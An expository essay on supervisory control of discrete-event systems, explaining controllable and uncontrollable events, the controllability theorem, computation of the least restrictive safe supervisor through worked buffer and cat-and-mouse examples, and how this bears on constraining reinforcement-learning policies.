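# Controllable and Uncontrollable Actions in Formal Control, and What They Mean for the Safety of Learned Policies

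## Events, supervisors and learned policies

In the control of systems that move in separate steps, engineers call a step controllable if their control device can prevent it and uncontrollable if it cannot. Starting a machine is usually controllable, because the device can leave the switch off, but a breakdown is not. The distinction comes from supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began in Toronto in the early 1980s. The distinction determines which safety rules a control device could enforce on a given system and which no device could, however well built.

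The same problem arises for learned policies, which also face events that no action can prevent. A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training rather than designed by hand. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. The extent to which the older proofs apply to learned policies depends on how well two kinds of mathematical model fit together, and they fit imperfectly.

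### Events, strings and the plant

Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, defines a discrete event system as one that changes through abrupt physical events, at irregular and possibly unknown intervals. Examples of such events are a customer joining a queue, a computer sending a packet, or a machine finishing a part. Control engineers call the system under control the plant, and a model of the plant includes everything it could do if nothing restricted it.

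The description is deliberately coarse. Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, compares it to the way of thinking of drivers, who think about the next turn and the light that may go red without solving a differential equation for the car's position. The description also fits software, and Cai's examples range from communication protocols to prompting ChatGPT.

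Σ is the finite set of event labels. A string is a finite sequence of labels, such as "start, finish, start", and ε is the empty string, which contains no events. One string is a prefix of another if the other begins with it. A language is any set of strings. The plant is a language L, the set of all physically possible strings. L contains every prefix of its own strings, because a plant that has done three things must already have done the first two.

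In practice, engineers draw the plant as an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows labelled with events. Following the arrows from the initial state gives a string in L. Some states are marked to show that a task is complete, and a plant is nonblocking if it can still get to a marked state from every state it can reach. The model records the order of events but not their timing or probabilities. It specifies only which events are possible after a given string.

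A specification is also a language, the set of strings that the safety rule allows. Ramadge and Wonham give an example from manufacturing, in which one event takes a part from a buffer (a holding place between machines) and another puts a part in. The rule that nobody takes a part from an empty buffer is expressed by the language of all strings in which no prefix has more removals than additions. A specification can be easy to write but impossible for any device to enforce, such as Cai's requirement that an office printer never break down.

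### What a supervisor does

The theory divides Σ into two disjoint sets, the controllable events Σc and the uncontrollable events Σu. Ramadge and Wonham give machine breakdown, packet loss in a communication channel and external disturbances as examples of uncontrollable events. An uncontrollable event need not be harmful or rare, although these examples are all misfortunes. In Cai's printer model, a person can start a job, stop it, fix the printer or sell it, and all four events are controllable. The uncontrollable events are "breakdown" and "auto finish", the normal successful end of a print job.

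Whether an event is controllable depends on the equipment. Cai attributes uncontrollability to "lack of technology" and gives the example of a warehouse robot that obeys traffic lights. The robot's move to the next area is controllable on a stretch of route with a light and uncontrollable on a stretch without one. Installing a light makes the move controllable, and a light failure can make it uncontrollable again. Keiren and Reniers (2025), in *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata*, give a rougher rule of thumb, that controllable events correspond to actuation and uncontrollable ones to sensing. Either way, an engineer classifies the events before proving anything, so a mistake in the classification carries into every proof that follows.

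A supervisor is a device that watches the events so far and disables some of the controllable ones. Formally it is a function f that assigns to each string w of the plant a set f(w) of enabled events, subject to

Σu ⊆ f(w) ⊆ Σ.

The left-hand inclusion is the important part because it keeps every uncontrollable event enabled, whatever has happened so far. The behaviour of the plant under supervision is defined one event at a time, starting with the empty string. If a string w belongs to it, then w followed by an event σ also belongs exactly when σ is in f(w) and the plant can produce σ at that point. Cai instead defines the function as a list of the events to disable. This describes the same supervisor, but the difference can confuse readers who move between the 1989 survey and the newer textbook.

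The function takes the whole string as its input, which matters if, for example, the owner wants to repair the printer after the first breakdown and sell it after the second. The printer is in the same "broken" state both times, so a supervisor that used only the state would have to disable the same events each time. A supervisor that uses the whole string can disable "sell" after the first breakdown and "fix" after the second.

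In the basic theory, a supervisor can forbid events but cannot force them. If three events are enabled, it cannot influence which of them happens next or make any of them happen at all. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that the theory's founders avoided the word "controller" because it conventionally meant a device that forces things to happen. They add that the theory can accommodate forcing when an engineer needs it.

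### What a learned policy does

A learned policy chooses which action to take. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of picking action a in state s. At each step, the learner picks an action from π, the environment moves to a new state according to p, and the learner receives the reward. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the subscripts count the steps. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

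Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, combine a supervisor with a learned policy. At each step, the supervisor restricts which actions are available, and the policy chooses among them. To their knowledge, this was the first work to connect supervisory control with reinforcement learning.

Raman and colleagues also point out where the models do not fit. A Markov decision process does not normally contain uncontrollable actions, because the modeller can include their effects in the probabilities. If a robot's motor fails on one move in a hundred, the action "forward" leads to the next square with probability 0.99 and to a state called "stuck" with probability 0.01, so the model does not need a separate "failure" event. Raman and colleagues accept this when the aim is to optimise an expected value, because calculating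 an average requires only the probabilities. If the safety rule concerns sequences that include the failure itself, the model must represent it as a separate event. The supervisor's guarantee must also cover every possible event, however unlikely.

Other work on learning has addressed an easier case. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) treats a learner's actions as events and restricts them with a supervisor, but assumes that every action is controllable. Σu is therefore empty, and the division of events doesn't limit what the supervisor can disable. The paper describes this setting as a special case of the older theory and leaves the mix of controllable and uncontrollable actions as a possible extension.

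### How the theory arose

In 1980 control theory was well established, but it dealt mostly with systems described by differential equations, and its main users were the process industries and the national space programmes. It did not cover factories, traffic, databases or logistics. According to Wonham and colleagues, people who studied those systems relied heavily on simulation and designed their control by hand, through trial and error, often without clearly separating the controller from the system it controlled.

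Wonham was already known for his work on the control of linear systems. According to the University of Toronto's *Memorial Tribute to Walter Murray Wonham* (2023), he taught Ramadge in the spring of 1979, and Ramadge later became his doctoral student. Ramadge and Wonham published the first proposal in a two-page conference paper, *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (1982).

Wonham and colleagues write that the response "ranged from indifference to hostility". Computer scientists found the use of finite automata trivial or nothing new. Control engineers found it impractical, and one anonymous reviewer for a leading journal wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". A third journal eventually accepted the full paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), which reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to a search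 for the largest enforceable language inside the allowed one. Christos Cassandras, a colleague, recalls on the memorial site *wmw memorial* that Wonham once shared with him some nasty reviews of an early paper. The reviews predicted that such systems had no future. Both accounts go back to Wonham, so the reviewers' side is missing. The field accepted the work fairly quickly. In January 1989 the *Proceedings of the IEEE* published an invited survey by Ramadge and Wonham that already covered extensions by other researchers.

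Some of the early friction may have arisen because "controllable" already had another meaning in control theory. Gilbert (1963) quotes Rudolf Kalman's definition, under which a system is controllable if some control action can take it from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time. IEEE's *Controllability* dates the formal concept to 1960. In supervisory control, by contrast, an event is controllable if the supervisor can disable it, and a specification is controllable if no uncontrollable event can break it. A plant may have a path from every state to every other and still have many uncontrollable events.

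Wonham and colleagues write that the new theory drew on Wonham's geometric work on linear systems. The designer there looks for the largest subspace with a required property, and in the new theory looks for the largest such language. Even within supervisory control, controllability has since been defined in several ways. Keiren and Reniers list ten definitions and show that they differ when the same event can lead from one state to several next states. In the plants considered here, an event leads from a given state to only one next state, so the original definition, in terms of languages, is enough.

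### A machine and a one-place buffer

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate their theory with a small factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts out of it. A simpler version, with one machine and a buffer that holds one part, is enough to show the difficulty. The controllable event "start" sets the machine working. The event "finish" ends the job and puts the part into the buffer. It is uncontrollable because the supervisor cannot prevent or delay it once the machine is running. The controllable event "remove" empties the buffer. So Σc contains "start" and "remove", and Σu contains only "finish". The buffer must never overflow.

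The machine is either idle or working, and the buffer is either empty or full, so the system has four states. It starts with the machine idle and the buffer empty.

| Machine | Buffer | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Empty | "start" sets the machine working |
| Working | Empty | "finish" leaves the machine idle and the buffer full |
| Idle | Full | "start" sets the machine working; "remove" empties the buffer |
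| Working | Full | "remove" empties the buffer; "finish" causes an overflow |

Overflow is a fifth condition, which the rule exists to exclude. The specification is the set of plant strings in which every prefix has at most one more "finish" event than "remove" events. It includes "start, finish, remove, start, finish" but not "start, finish, start, finish", because the last event in that string delivers a second part to a full buffer. A supervisor for this plant may disable "start" and "remove" at any time, but it may never disable "finish" and cannot force anyone to remove a part.

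A reinforcement learner controlling the same plant would have the actions "start", "remove" and "wait", with a reward for each part removed and a penalty for each overflow. The event "finish" would appear only in the transition probabilities, perhaps as a one-in-five chance per time step that a working machine completes its part.

### Proofs, simulations, fault trials and service records

A proof about this buffer covers every string the model permits, including strings of ten million events that no one will ever observe, but it doesn't cover behavior the model omits. If the switch behind "start" can stick in the on position and the model leaves this out, the theorem is still true of the model but may not hold for the real machine.

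Ramadge and Wonham note that models with random timing are in general too complex to solve on paper, which led researchers to use simulation for quantitative answers. Simulation can estimate how often a particular policy overflows the buffer, and a single overflow refutes a claim that it never does. Runs without an overflow can't prove that claim. If 3,000 independent runs produce no overflow, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand runs, but only for conditions like the simulated ones.

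In a fault trial, someone deliberately breaks a component, for example by jamming the "start" switch, and watches what the supervisor or the policy does next. This tests the division of events into controllable and uncontrollable, which a proof assumes. It can show how a system copes with the faults that the testers thought of and could produce.

A service record reflects real operators, real wear and faults that nobody anticipated. To calculate an accident rate from it, an investigator needs the hours of operation as well as the number of accidents. The investigator also needs to know how often the danger arose, because ten years without an overflow are poor evidence that the supervisor works if the buffer was almost never full. If an alert operator stood next to the machine the whole time, the record alone cannot show whether the operator or the supervisor prevented an overflow.

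## The condition a safety rule must meet to be enforceable

A supervisor for the one-place buffer can hold back "start" and "remove" but not "finish". Whether it can enforce a given rule depends on whether a single uncontrollable event could take the plant from obeying the rule to breaking it. Ramadge and Wonham turned this condition into a one-line test and proved that a supervisor can exactly enforce a rule if and only if the rule passes.

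### The condition in symbols and in words

Let G be the automaton that models the plant, L(G) the set of all strings it can produce, and K the specification. K̄, read "K-bar", is the set of all prefixes of strings in K, including the strings of K themselves. The specification meets the controllability condition if

K̄Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄.

K̄Σu is the set of strings formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a string in K̄. "∩ L(G)" keeps only the strings that the plant can physically produce, and "⊆ K̄" requires the rule to allow all of them. So if the plant has kept to the rule so far and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the rule must allow that event.

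A rule can ignore uncontrollable events that are impossible at the time. When the machine is idle, for example, "finish" cannot happen, so the rule doesn't need to allow for it. The condition does not involve probabilities. It does not involve controllable events either, because a supervisor can disable them whenever the rule requires. If Σu is empty, every rule meets the condition, which is why the earlier work on constrained exploration, where all actions were controllable, never needed to check it. If every event is uncontrollable, the only non-empty rule that meets the condition is the one that allows everything the plant can do.

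In Cai's phrase, the safe behaviour must be "invariant under uncontrollable flows". A single uncontrollable move can break this condition. In his warehouse example, a robot must never enter the area where people work, which it can reach from either of two neighbouring areas. A traffic light controls the move from one, but the move from the other has no light, so the rule cannot be enforced, however reliable the existing light is.

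### The theorem and its proof

Suppose K is not empty and the plant can produce every string in K̄. By the theorem, there is a supervisor under which the plant produces exactly K̄ if and only if K meets the controllability condition. "Exactly" means that no forbidden string can occur and every allowed string remains possible. K must not be empty because, under any supervisor, the plant still produces the empty string ε, in which nothing has happened yet.

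To prove the "if" part, assume that K meets the condition and build the supervisor. After any allowed string w, let it enable the events

f(w) = Σu ∪ {σ ∈ Σc : wσ ∈ K̄},

where wσ means w followed by σ. This supervisor leaves all uncontrollable events enabled, as it must, and enables a controllable event only when the resulting string is allowed. After a forbidden string it may enable everything, since no such string will occur. To see why, follow the plant one event at a time:

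1. Before anything happens, the string is ε, which is in K̄ because K is not empty.
2. Suppose the string so far is w, and w is allowed. If the plant can produce a controllable event σ next, the supervisor enables it exactly when wσ is allowed.
3. If the plant can produce an uncontrollable event σ next, the supervisor leaves it enabled, and the condition guarantees that wσ is allowed.
4. So every step that can happen leads to an allowed string. Every allowed next step can also happen, because the plant can produce it and the supervisor enables it. Repeating the argument covers strings of every length.

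For the "only if" part, assume that some supervisor achieves exactly K̄. Let w be any string in K̄, and let σ be any uncontrollable event that the plant can produce after w. Every string in K̄ can occur under this supervisor, so w can. The supervisor cannot disable σ, so wσ can occur too. Only strings in K̄ can occur under this supervisor, so wσ is in K̄, as the condition requires.

The "only if" part assumes only that the supervisor leaves uncontrollable events enabled, so it holds however much memory the supervisor has and whether an engineer wrote the supervisor or training produced it. If a device can only remove options from a learned policy, more training will not let it exactly enforce a rule that fails the test. Changing the plant might make the rule enforceable, for instance by putting a traffic light on the robot's other route.

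Current work still starts from this theorem. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates it for a supervisor that can observe only some events, a limitation that adds a requirement called observability.

### The buffer rule fails

The string "start, finish, start" obeys the buffer rule but leaves the buffer full and the machine working, so "finish" can happen next and overflow the buffer. An uncontrollable event can therefore extend an allowed string into a forbidden one, and this one case shows that no supervisor can enforce the rule exactly as written.

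The overflow is not inevitable, since someone may remove the first part before the machine finishes the second. Consistent with the theorem, a supervisor can still prevent overflow by also disabling "start" while the buffer is full. This enforces a stricter rule than the original, because it also rules out some harmless strings, such as "start, finish, start, remove".

### Tasks that must also be completable

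A rule may also have to leave the plant able to complete its tasks. Let Lm(G) be the set of strings that end in a marked state. For a non-empty K inside Lm(G), Ramadge and Wonham prove that there is a nonblocking supervisor whose completed tasks are exactly K if and only if K meets the controllability condition and

K̄ ∩ Lm(G) = K.

The controllability condition is now stricter, because K̄ contains only strings that can still lead to an allowed, completed task. A string that leads to a dead end is outside K̄ even if nothing dangerous has happened. If an uncontrollable event can take the plant into a dead end, the rule fails the condition, just as it would if the event caused an overflow.

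The extra equation requires K to include any completed task that the plant passes through on the way to another. Suppose a task is complete whenever the machine is idle and the buffer is empty, and the specification contains only the string "start, finish, remove, start, finish, remove". The plant has already completed a task after the first "remove", and disabling events cannot change that, so the specification fails. Cai needs only the controllability condition because he lets the specification, rather than the plant, determine which strings are marked as completed tasks.

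Both versions guarantee only that a task can still be completed, not that anyone will complete it.

### What the check costs

To check the condition, a program follows the plant and the specification side by side from their initial states. At each pair of states it reaches, it looks for an uncontrollable event that the plant can produce but the specification does not allow. If the plant has m states and the specification has n, there are at most mn pairs, so the work grows in proportion to mn.

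Cai's software also lists the states where a rule fails. For the rule that a printer must never break down, it returns the "working" state, from which a breakdown is possible. The buffer rule would fail in the state where the machine is working and the buffer is full.

But m itself grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten independent machines with three states each (idle, working and down) together have 59,049 states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. In *Modeling guidelines for component-based supervisory control synthesis*, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues report that a single supervisor for the whole model of a waterway lock in Tilburg, the Netherlands, has 6.0 × 10²⁴ states.

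For two rules of n states each and a plant of m states, checking the rules separately takes work proportional to nm, while checking them together takes work proportional to n²m. Ramadge and Wonham show that two rules that pass separately also pass together if each contains all prefixes of its own strings. An ordinary "this must never happen" rule meets this condition. Rules about completing tasks may not, and two supervisors that are each nonblocking can block the plant when they run together.

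### Models in which one event has several outcomes

The theorem does not cover nondeterministic models, in which the same event can lead from one state to several next states, as often happens in Markov decision processes. A modeller can make such a model deterministic by giving each outcome its own uncontrollable event, but this may not be possible if the supervisor cannot tell the outcomes apart.

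Keiren and Reniers compare ten definitions of controllability and find that five of them, including the original, agree when both the plant and the supervisor are deterministic. The five definitions no longer all agree when both are nondeterministic. Suppose that "finish" is uncontrollable and that after "start" the supervisor may end up in either of two internal states, one that enables "finish" and one that disables it. The original condition is defined only in terms of strings. It is met here because the supervisor permits the string "start, finish", even though the supervisor sometimes tries to disable "finish".

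Two later definitions, by Flordal and Malik and by Kushi and Takai, catch this mistake. They require "finish" to be enabled in every internal state that the supervisor could have reached. Keiren and Reniers prove that the two definitions are equivalent and find that they are the only existing alternatives that guarantee the original condition in the general case.

Under the later definitions, the test can also fail when the supervisor disables nothing. Suppose that "start" may leave a machine either working or jammed, and that only a working machine can finish. A supervisor that always enables "finish" passes the test. But if an engineer tests the supervised plant instead of the supervisor, the test fails, because "finish" is impossible in the jammed state, although the plant could have finished after the same string. Keiren and Reniers give an abstract example in which the supervisor disables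 nothing, so the supervised and unsupervised plants are identical. They still think testing the supervised plant is more useful in practice. A claim that a nondeterministic design "is controllable" therefore means little unless it specifies the definition and the two models compared.

Another line of work does not require an exact match. The basic problem in *The Similarity Control Problem with Required Events* (2026) is to find a supervisor such that the specification can simulate every step of the supervised plant. A solution exists if and only if the specification can simulate the plant's uncontrollable steps, because the supervisor in this basic problem is free to disable all other steps.

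### How engineers classify events

The theorem assumes the events are already divided into Σc and Σu, but in practice someone has to classify each one. Eclipse's *Module 3.2*, from a course for an open-source toolkit for designing supervisors, leaves this to the modeller. It starts from the usual rule of thumb that actuator events are controllable and sensor events are not. For a supervisor that manages other controllers, it extends the rule by generally treating commands to those controllers as controllable and signals from them as uncontrollable.

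A push button counts as a sensor because the supervisor cannot stop a person from pressing it. The supervisor can still control what happens afterwards. For example, it could prevent the motor from starting while someone is close to the machine, though the machine would need an extra sensor to detect that person.

Eclipse's *Event controllability* also discusses the limit sensor, which switches on when a moving part reaches the end of its travel. Switching on is an uncontrollable event because the sensor is physically tied to the part's position. But the supervisor can prevent it indirectly by stopping the motor before the part gets there.

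The same reasoning explains why a command can be controllable when its completion is not. The supervisor can prevent a particular "finish" only by preventing the "start" that leads to it.

Modellers can disagree about how to apply the rule of thumb. The Eclipse course has a quiz about a car with four events: a breakdown, a call to the mechanic, the start of the repair and the end of the repair. In the answer key, only the breakdown is uncontrollable. The end of the repair is therefore controllable, although it resembles the end of a machining job, which modellers usually treat as uncontrollable.

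Goorden and colleagues are also inconsistent in their model of two machines with a buffer between them. They label the first machine's "finish" event as uncontrollable in the diagram but as controllable in the written requirement, which says that this machine may finish only when the buffer is empty. This is probably a typo, but the label determines whether the requirement is enforceable. The supervisor can hold back a controllable "finish" until the buffer is empty, but if the event is uncontrollable, the requirement fails for the same reason as the buffer rule above.

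Goorden and colleagues also describe an actual production line in more detail. An actuator moves each part from the previous work station into the buffer, and the supervisor may switch the actuator on only if a sensor shows that the buffer is not full. The supervisor can now enforce the requirement as written, because it can withhold the command that puts a part into the buffer. Goorden and colleagues recommend modelling at this level, with one event for each change in a signal to an actuator or from a sensor.

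Applied work often assumes more about controllable events than the theorem does, which requires only that the supervisor can prevent them. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) cites an earlier paper whose four case studies all assumed that the controller could force every controllable event to happen. It also cites critics who say that only preventing events is the wrong model for most real systems. An engineer who labels an event "controllable" may therefore mean that the controller triggers it.

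### When a label is wrong

If an engineer wrongly lists "finish" as controllable, Σu is empty and the buffer rule passes the test. The construction in the proof then gives a supervisor that disables "finish" after "start, finish, start". The proof is valid for the model, but in the factory disabling "finish" has no effect on a running machine, so the buffer can overflow at the fourth event.

The theorem can also show which labels matter. Let Σ′u be the set of events that are actually uncontrollable, including any that the engineer wrongly listed as controllable. The supervisor built in the proof still works if and only if the rule passes the test with Σ′u in place of Σu. If the rule passes, the supervisor never disables a mislabelled event that could happen. If it fails, some event in Σ′u leads from an allowed string to a forbidden one.

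An engineer can therefore move one event at a time from Σc to Σu and repeat the check. For example, the stricter buffer rule also forbids "start" while the buffer is full. Moving "remove" doesn't change the result, because the supervisor never disables that event, but moving "start" makes the rule fail the check. The guarantee thus depends on the supervisor being able to prevent "start", and would be lost if the switch behind "start" failed.

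The opposite mistake, listing a controllable event as uncontrollable, is safer. It leaves the supervisor fewer options, but any rule that passes is still enforceable. However, a workable design may look impossible. If both "start" and "finish" are listed as uncontrollable, for example, the plant can go from empty to overflowing without any controllable event, so no supervisor can prevent the overflow. According to Eclipse's *Resolving issues with too limited behavior*, the toolkit reports an "empty supervisor" when no supervisor can satisfy the requirements. The engineer then knows to look for a problem, but gets no such warning when an event is wrongly listed as controllable.

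Simulation may not reveal the mistake either. In a simulator, removing an action from a learned policy's options always works, because the program never carries it out. On a real robot, removing "forward" may not prevent forward movement if the robot is on a slope and its brakes are weak. If the simulator and the proof both assume that the supervisor can stop the robot, their agreement is not evidence that it can.

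A model can in effect disable an uncontrollable event even when every event is correctly labeled as controllable or uncontrollable. *Distributed Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delay* (2012) considers events that one part of a system reports to another over a channel with a delay. In one of its examples, the channel model prevents an uncontrollable event from happening again while the previous report is still on its way, although the real event could happen again at any time. The model leaves out the sequences in which it does, so the paper adds a check for this kind of blocking.

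Including too many strings in the model causes a different problem. Goorden and colleagues describe a requirement that an actuator may be switched off only when two sensors are both on. The model treats the sensors as independent, and the supervisor designed from it is nonblocking in the model. In the real system, the sensors can never be on together, for example because they sit at opposite ends of a hydraulic arm's travel. Once the actuator is on, the supervisor can never allow it to be switched off. The system still obeys the requirement, because removing impossible strings from a model cannot create a new violation, but it cannot complete its task, because the hardware cannot produce any of the strings that completed the task in the model.

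## Computing the largest part of a rule that can be enforced

The buffer rule fails the controllability condition, but a supervisor can still prevent every overflow by enforcing a stricter rule, "disable start while the buffer is full". Other stricter rules would also prevent overflow, including the useless rule of never letting the machine start. Wonham and colleagues recall that disabling every controllable event often solved the control problem trivially, so the founders of the theory also required the supervisor to disable as little as possible. For the plants considered so far, exactly one least restrictive solution always exists, and a short algorithm computes it.

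### Why there is one best answer

Suppose a specification K fails the condition. If K₁ and K₂ are any two parts of K that meet it, their union K₁ ∪ K₂ meets it too. To prove this, let w be any prefix of a string in the union, and let σ be any uncontrollable event that the plant can produce after w.

1. Every string in the union comes from K₁ or K₂, so w is a prefix of a string in one of them, say K₁. Moor, Schmidt and Schmuck (2020) express this step by saying that taking prefixes "distributes over arbitrary unions".
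2. K₁ meets the condition, so wσ is also a prefix of a string in K₁.
3. That string belongs to the union, so wσ is a prefix of a string in the union, as the condition requires.

The argument works for any number of parts, even infinitely many, so the union of all the parts of K that meet the condition also meets it. This union contains every such part and is therefore the largest enforceable part of K, written K↑.

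If a supervisor keeps the plant within K, the plant's behaviour under it is a part of K that meets the condition, so every string the supervisor allows lies in K↑. An engineer also never has to choose between the actions that different safe supervisors allow. If one safe supervisor allows "start" in some situation and another allows "remove" in a different one, there is a safe supervisor that allows both.

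This property holds in the basic model, but Ramadge and Wonham note that it fails in some extensions with communication delays or simultaneous events. It can also fail when the supervisor cannot see every event. Without it, a designer may have to search through many candidates, none of which contains all the others.

"Best" here means only "least restrictive". A factory might prefer a stricter supervisor that saves energy or reduces wear, but K↑ includes no ranking of the behaviours it contains. A learned policy can choose among them. A supervisor that enforces K↑ leaves the policy every behaviour that some safe supervisor could allow, and the policy can then be trained to maximise reward within that set.

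### Deleting states until nothing changes

The algorithm works on a diagram that combines the plant with the specification, so that each state records both where the plant is and what the rule needs to remember. A state is forbidden if the plant has broken the rule by the time it gets there. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Delete every forbidden state.
2. Delete every remaining state from which a single uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
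3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing more.

The supervisor then disables any controllable event that would lead from a surviving state to a deleted one.

If the initial state survives, the supervisor can keep the plant within the surviving states forever. It blocks every controllable event that would lead out of them, and no uncontrollable event leads out, because step 2 would have deleted any state where one did. From every deleted state, a chain of uncontrollable events leads to a forbidden state (the chain is empty if the deleted state is itself forbidden). No supervisor can interrupt that chain, so every safe supervisor must avoid the deleted states. The procedure ends because the diagram is finite and every round except the last deletes at least one state.

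Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, described the computation in terms of languages instead of states. They defined an operator Ω, where Ω(J) is the set of strings of K along which no uncontrollable event can lead outside the prefixes of J. The computation starts with K₀ = K and sets Kⱼ₊₁ = Ω(Kⱼ). K↑ is the largest language that Ω leaves unchanged. The sequence reaches K↑ in finitely many steps when finite automata describe the plant and the rule.

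### The buffer, solved

The one-place buffer has four ordinary states and a fifth, "overflow", which the rule forbids. After deleting "overflow", the algorithm deletes "working, full", because "finish" leads from there to "overflow". It deletes this state even though "remove" leads from it to a safe one, since the supervisor cannot make anyone remove the part in time.

The three remaining states are "idle, empty", "working, empty" and "idle, full". The only uncontrollable event, "finish", is possible only in "working, empty", and it leads to "idle, full", which has not been deleted, so the deletion stops. The only controllable event that still leads to a deleted state is "start" in "idle, full", so the supervisor disables "start" while the buffer is full.

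The remaining behaviour is a single cycle of "start", "finish" and "remove". The machine can no longer work on a second part while the first is waiting, and by the argument above no supervisor could safely allow it to.

In Ramadge and Wonham's factory, where two machines feed a larger buffer, the solution follows the same pattern. The supervisor counts the empty places in the buffer, subtracts the number of feeding machines that are running, and disables both "start" events when the result is zero. This ensures that every part in progress will have a place in the buffer.

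### Rules about finishing a task

A supervisor can obey a safety rule by bringing the plant to a standstill. If the plant must also remain able to complete its task, the algorithm needs a second kind of deletion, which removes every state that has no path to a completed task through the surviving states. We call this the dead-end deletion, and the deletion described above the safety deletion.

A change to the buffer example shows that the two must alternate. Suppose the machine can break down while working, "breakdown" is uncontrollable, and nobody can repair the machine. Suppose also that the task is complete when the machine is idle and a finished part is in the buffer.

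| Stage | Deletion | States deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | "overflow", "working, full" | "finish" could cause an overflow |
| 2 | Dead-end | "broken, empty", "broken, full" | A broken machine never becomes idle again |
| 3 | Safety | "working, empty" | "breakdown" leads to a state deleted in stage 2 |
| 4 | Dead-end | "idle, empty" | The only way to make a part was through "working, empty" |

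A program that ran each deletion only once would stop after stage 2 and allow "start", after which a breakdown could leave the plant unable to finish. The full procedure deletes the initial state, "idle, empty", so no supervisor can guarantee that the task stays achievable.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a completed task. If the task is instead complete when the machine is idle and the buffer is empty, stage 4 does not remove the initial state, and the resulting supervisor never allows the machine to start. This supervisor is safe and nonblocking, but only because doing nothing counts as completing the task. If someone can repair the machine and return it to idle, the computation removes only the states in stage 1, and the resulting supervisor again disables "start" while the buffer is full.

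The computation may have to remove even a state that marks a completed task. *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, 2020) gives an example in which the plant can complete its task in a state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a dead end. The supervisor must keep the plant out of that state and let it finish in another.

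### The cat, the mouse and the door that stays open

Ramadge and Wonham's best-known example is a maze with five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. A cat starts in room 2 and a mouse in room 4. Each door is for only one of the animals, and nearly all the doors are one-way. The supervisor can open and close every door except one, a cat door that connects rooms 1 and 3 in both directions. The cat and the mouse must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. Ramadge and Wonham suggest that the animals could represent autonomous vehicles in a factory.

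Of the 25 combinations of rooms, the rule forbids the five in which the animals share a room. The safety deletion then removes two more, leaving 18. In those two, one animal is in room 1 and the other is in room 3, so the cat could walk through the open door and meet the mouse.

The dead-end deletion removes nine of these. For example, if the cat is in room 0 and the mouse in room 3, the cat can go only to room 1 or room 3, and the mouse only to room 0. All three moves lead to deleted combinations, so the supervisor would have to close every door and neither animal could ever get home. No move through the open door leads out of the nine remaining combinations, so the algorithm stops. The animals can reach six of the nine from their starting rooms.

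In the resulting strategy, either animal may leave its room at first. If the cat leaves room 2 first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in room 4, and the cat may roam the other rooms until it returns. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in room 2, and the mouse may use rooms 0, 3 and 4. The supervisor needs only two internal states.

The open door is a direct danger in only two combinations, but once those two are deleted, the animals cannot get home from nine others. If the supervisor could close that door as well, the algorithm would delete only the five combinations in which the animals share a room, and they could reach 18 combinations instead of six. The number of states from which an uncontrollable event causes immediate harm can therefore greatly understate how much freedom the event takes away.

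### The plant as an opponent

Computer scientists developed much the same algorithm in reactive synthesis, which aims to construct programs that meet a specification whatever their environment does. Schmuck and colleagues connect the two fields by treating supervision as a game between two players. At each turn, the supervisor chooses which events to enable, always including the uncontrollable ones, and the plant picks one of the enabled events. A state is winning if the supervisor can meet the specification from there whatever the plant picks. A suitable supervisor exists if and only if the initial state is winning.

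When the rule only forbids certain states, the problem is a safety game, which the supervisor wins if play never enters a forbidden state. The uncontrollable events are moves the opponent can make without permission, and the safety deletion finds the states from which the opponent can force a win. According to *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete-event Systems* (2018), the time needed to solve such a game grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions. The winning strategy can also be positional, so each choice depends only on the current state of the game. Such a strategy can still have the owner repair the printer after one breakdown and sell it after the next, because the state of the game also records any history the specification depends on, here the number of breakdowns.

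Because the opponent in this game does not play at random, it may repeatedly choose a one-in-a-million event at the worst possible moment. A winning strategy must allow for this, so it may forbid useful actions because of a sequence of events that almost never occurs. Designers of shields for learned policies solve the same kind of game.

The opponent is less hostile when a rule is about finishing a task, because the nonblocking property requires only that the plant can still finish. Schmuck and colleagues show that the result is a cooperative version of a Büchi game. In an ordinary Büchi game, a player must make play pass through marked states infinitely often, whatever the opponent does. Such games may have no least restrictive winning strategy. Suppose a player can choose between "wait" and "finish", and wins by finishing. A strategy that requires finishing after a fixed number of waits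 wins, however large that number is, but a strategy that allows any number of waits also allows the player to wait forever and lose. That strategy still satisfies the nonblocking property, because "finish" always remains possible.

*Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis* (Hausmann, Jha and Piterman) turns the problem into an ordinary Büchi game, although many researchers had believed that no winning condition on individual plays could capture the nonblocking property. Each state of the plant becomes two positions. In one, the opponent either makes an uncontrollable move or hands over the turn. In the other, the supervisor's side either chooses any event possible in that state, including an uncontrollable one, or hands the turn back. Every uncontrollable move by the opponent counts in the supervisor's favour, so an opponent that makes such moves forever loses. An opponent that eventually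 stops must let the supervisor's side steer the plant to a completed task.

### What the computation costs

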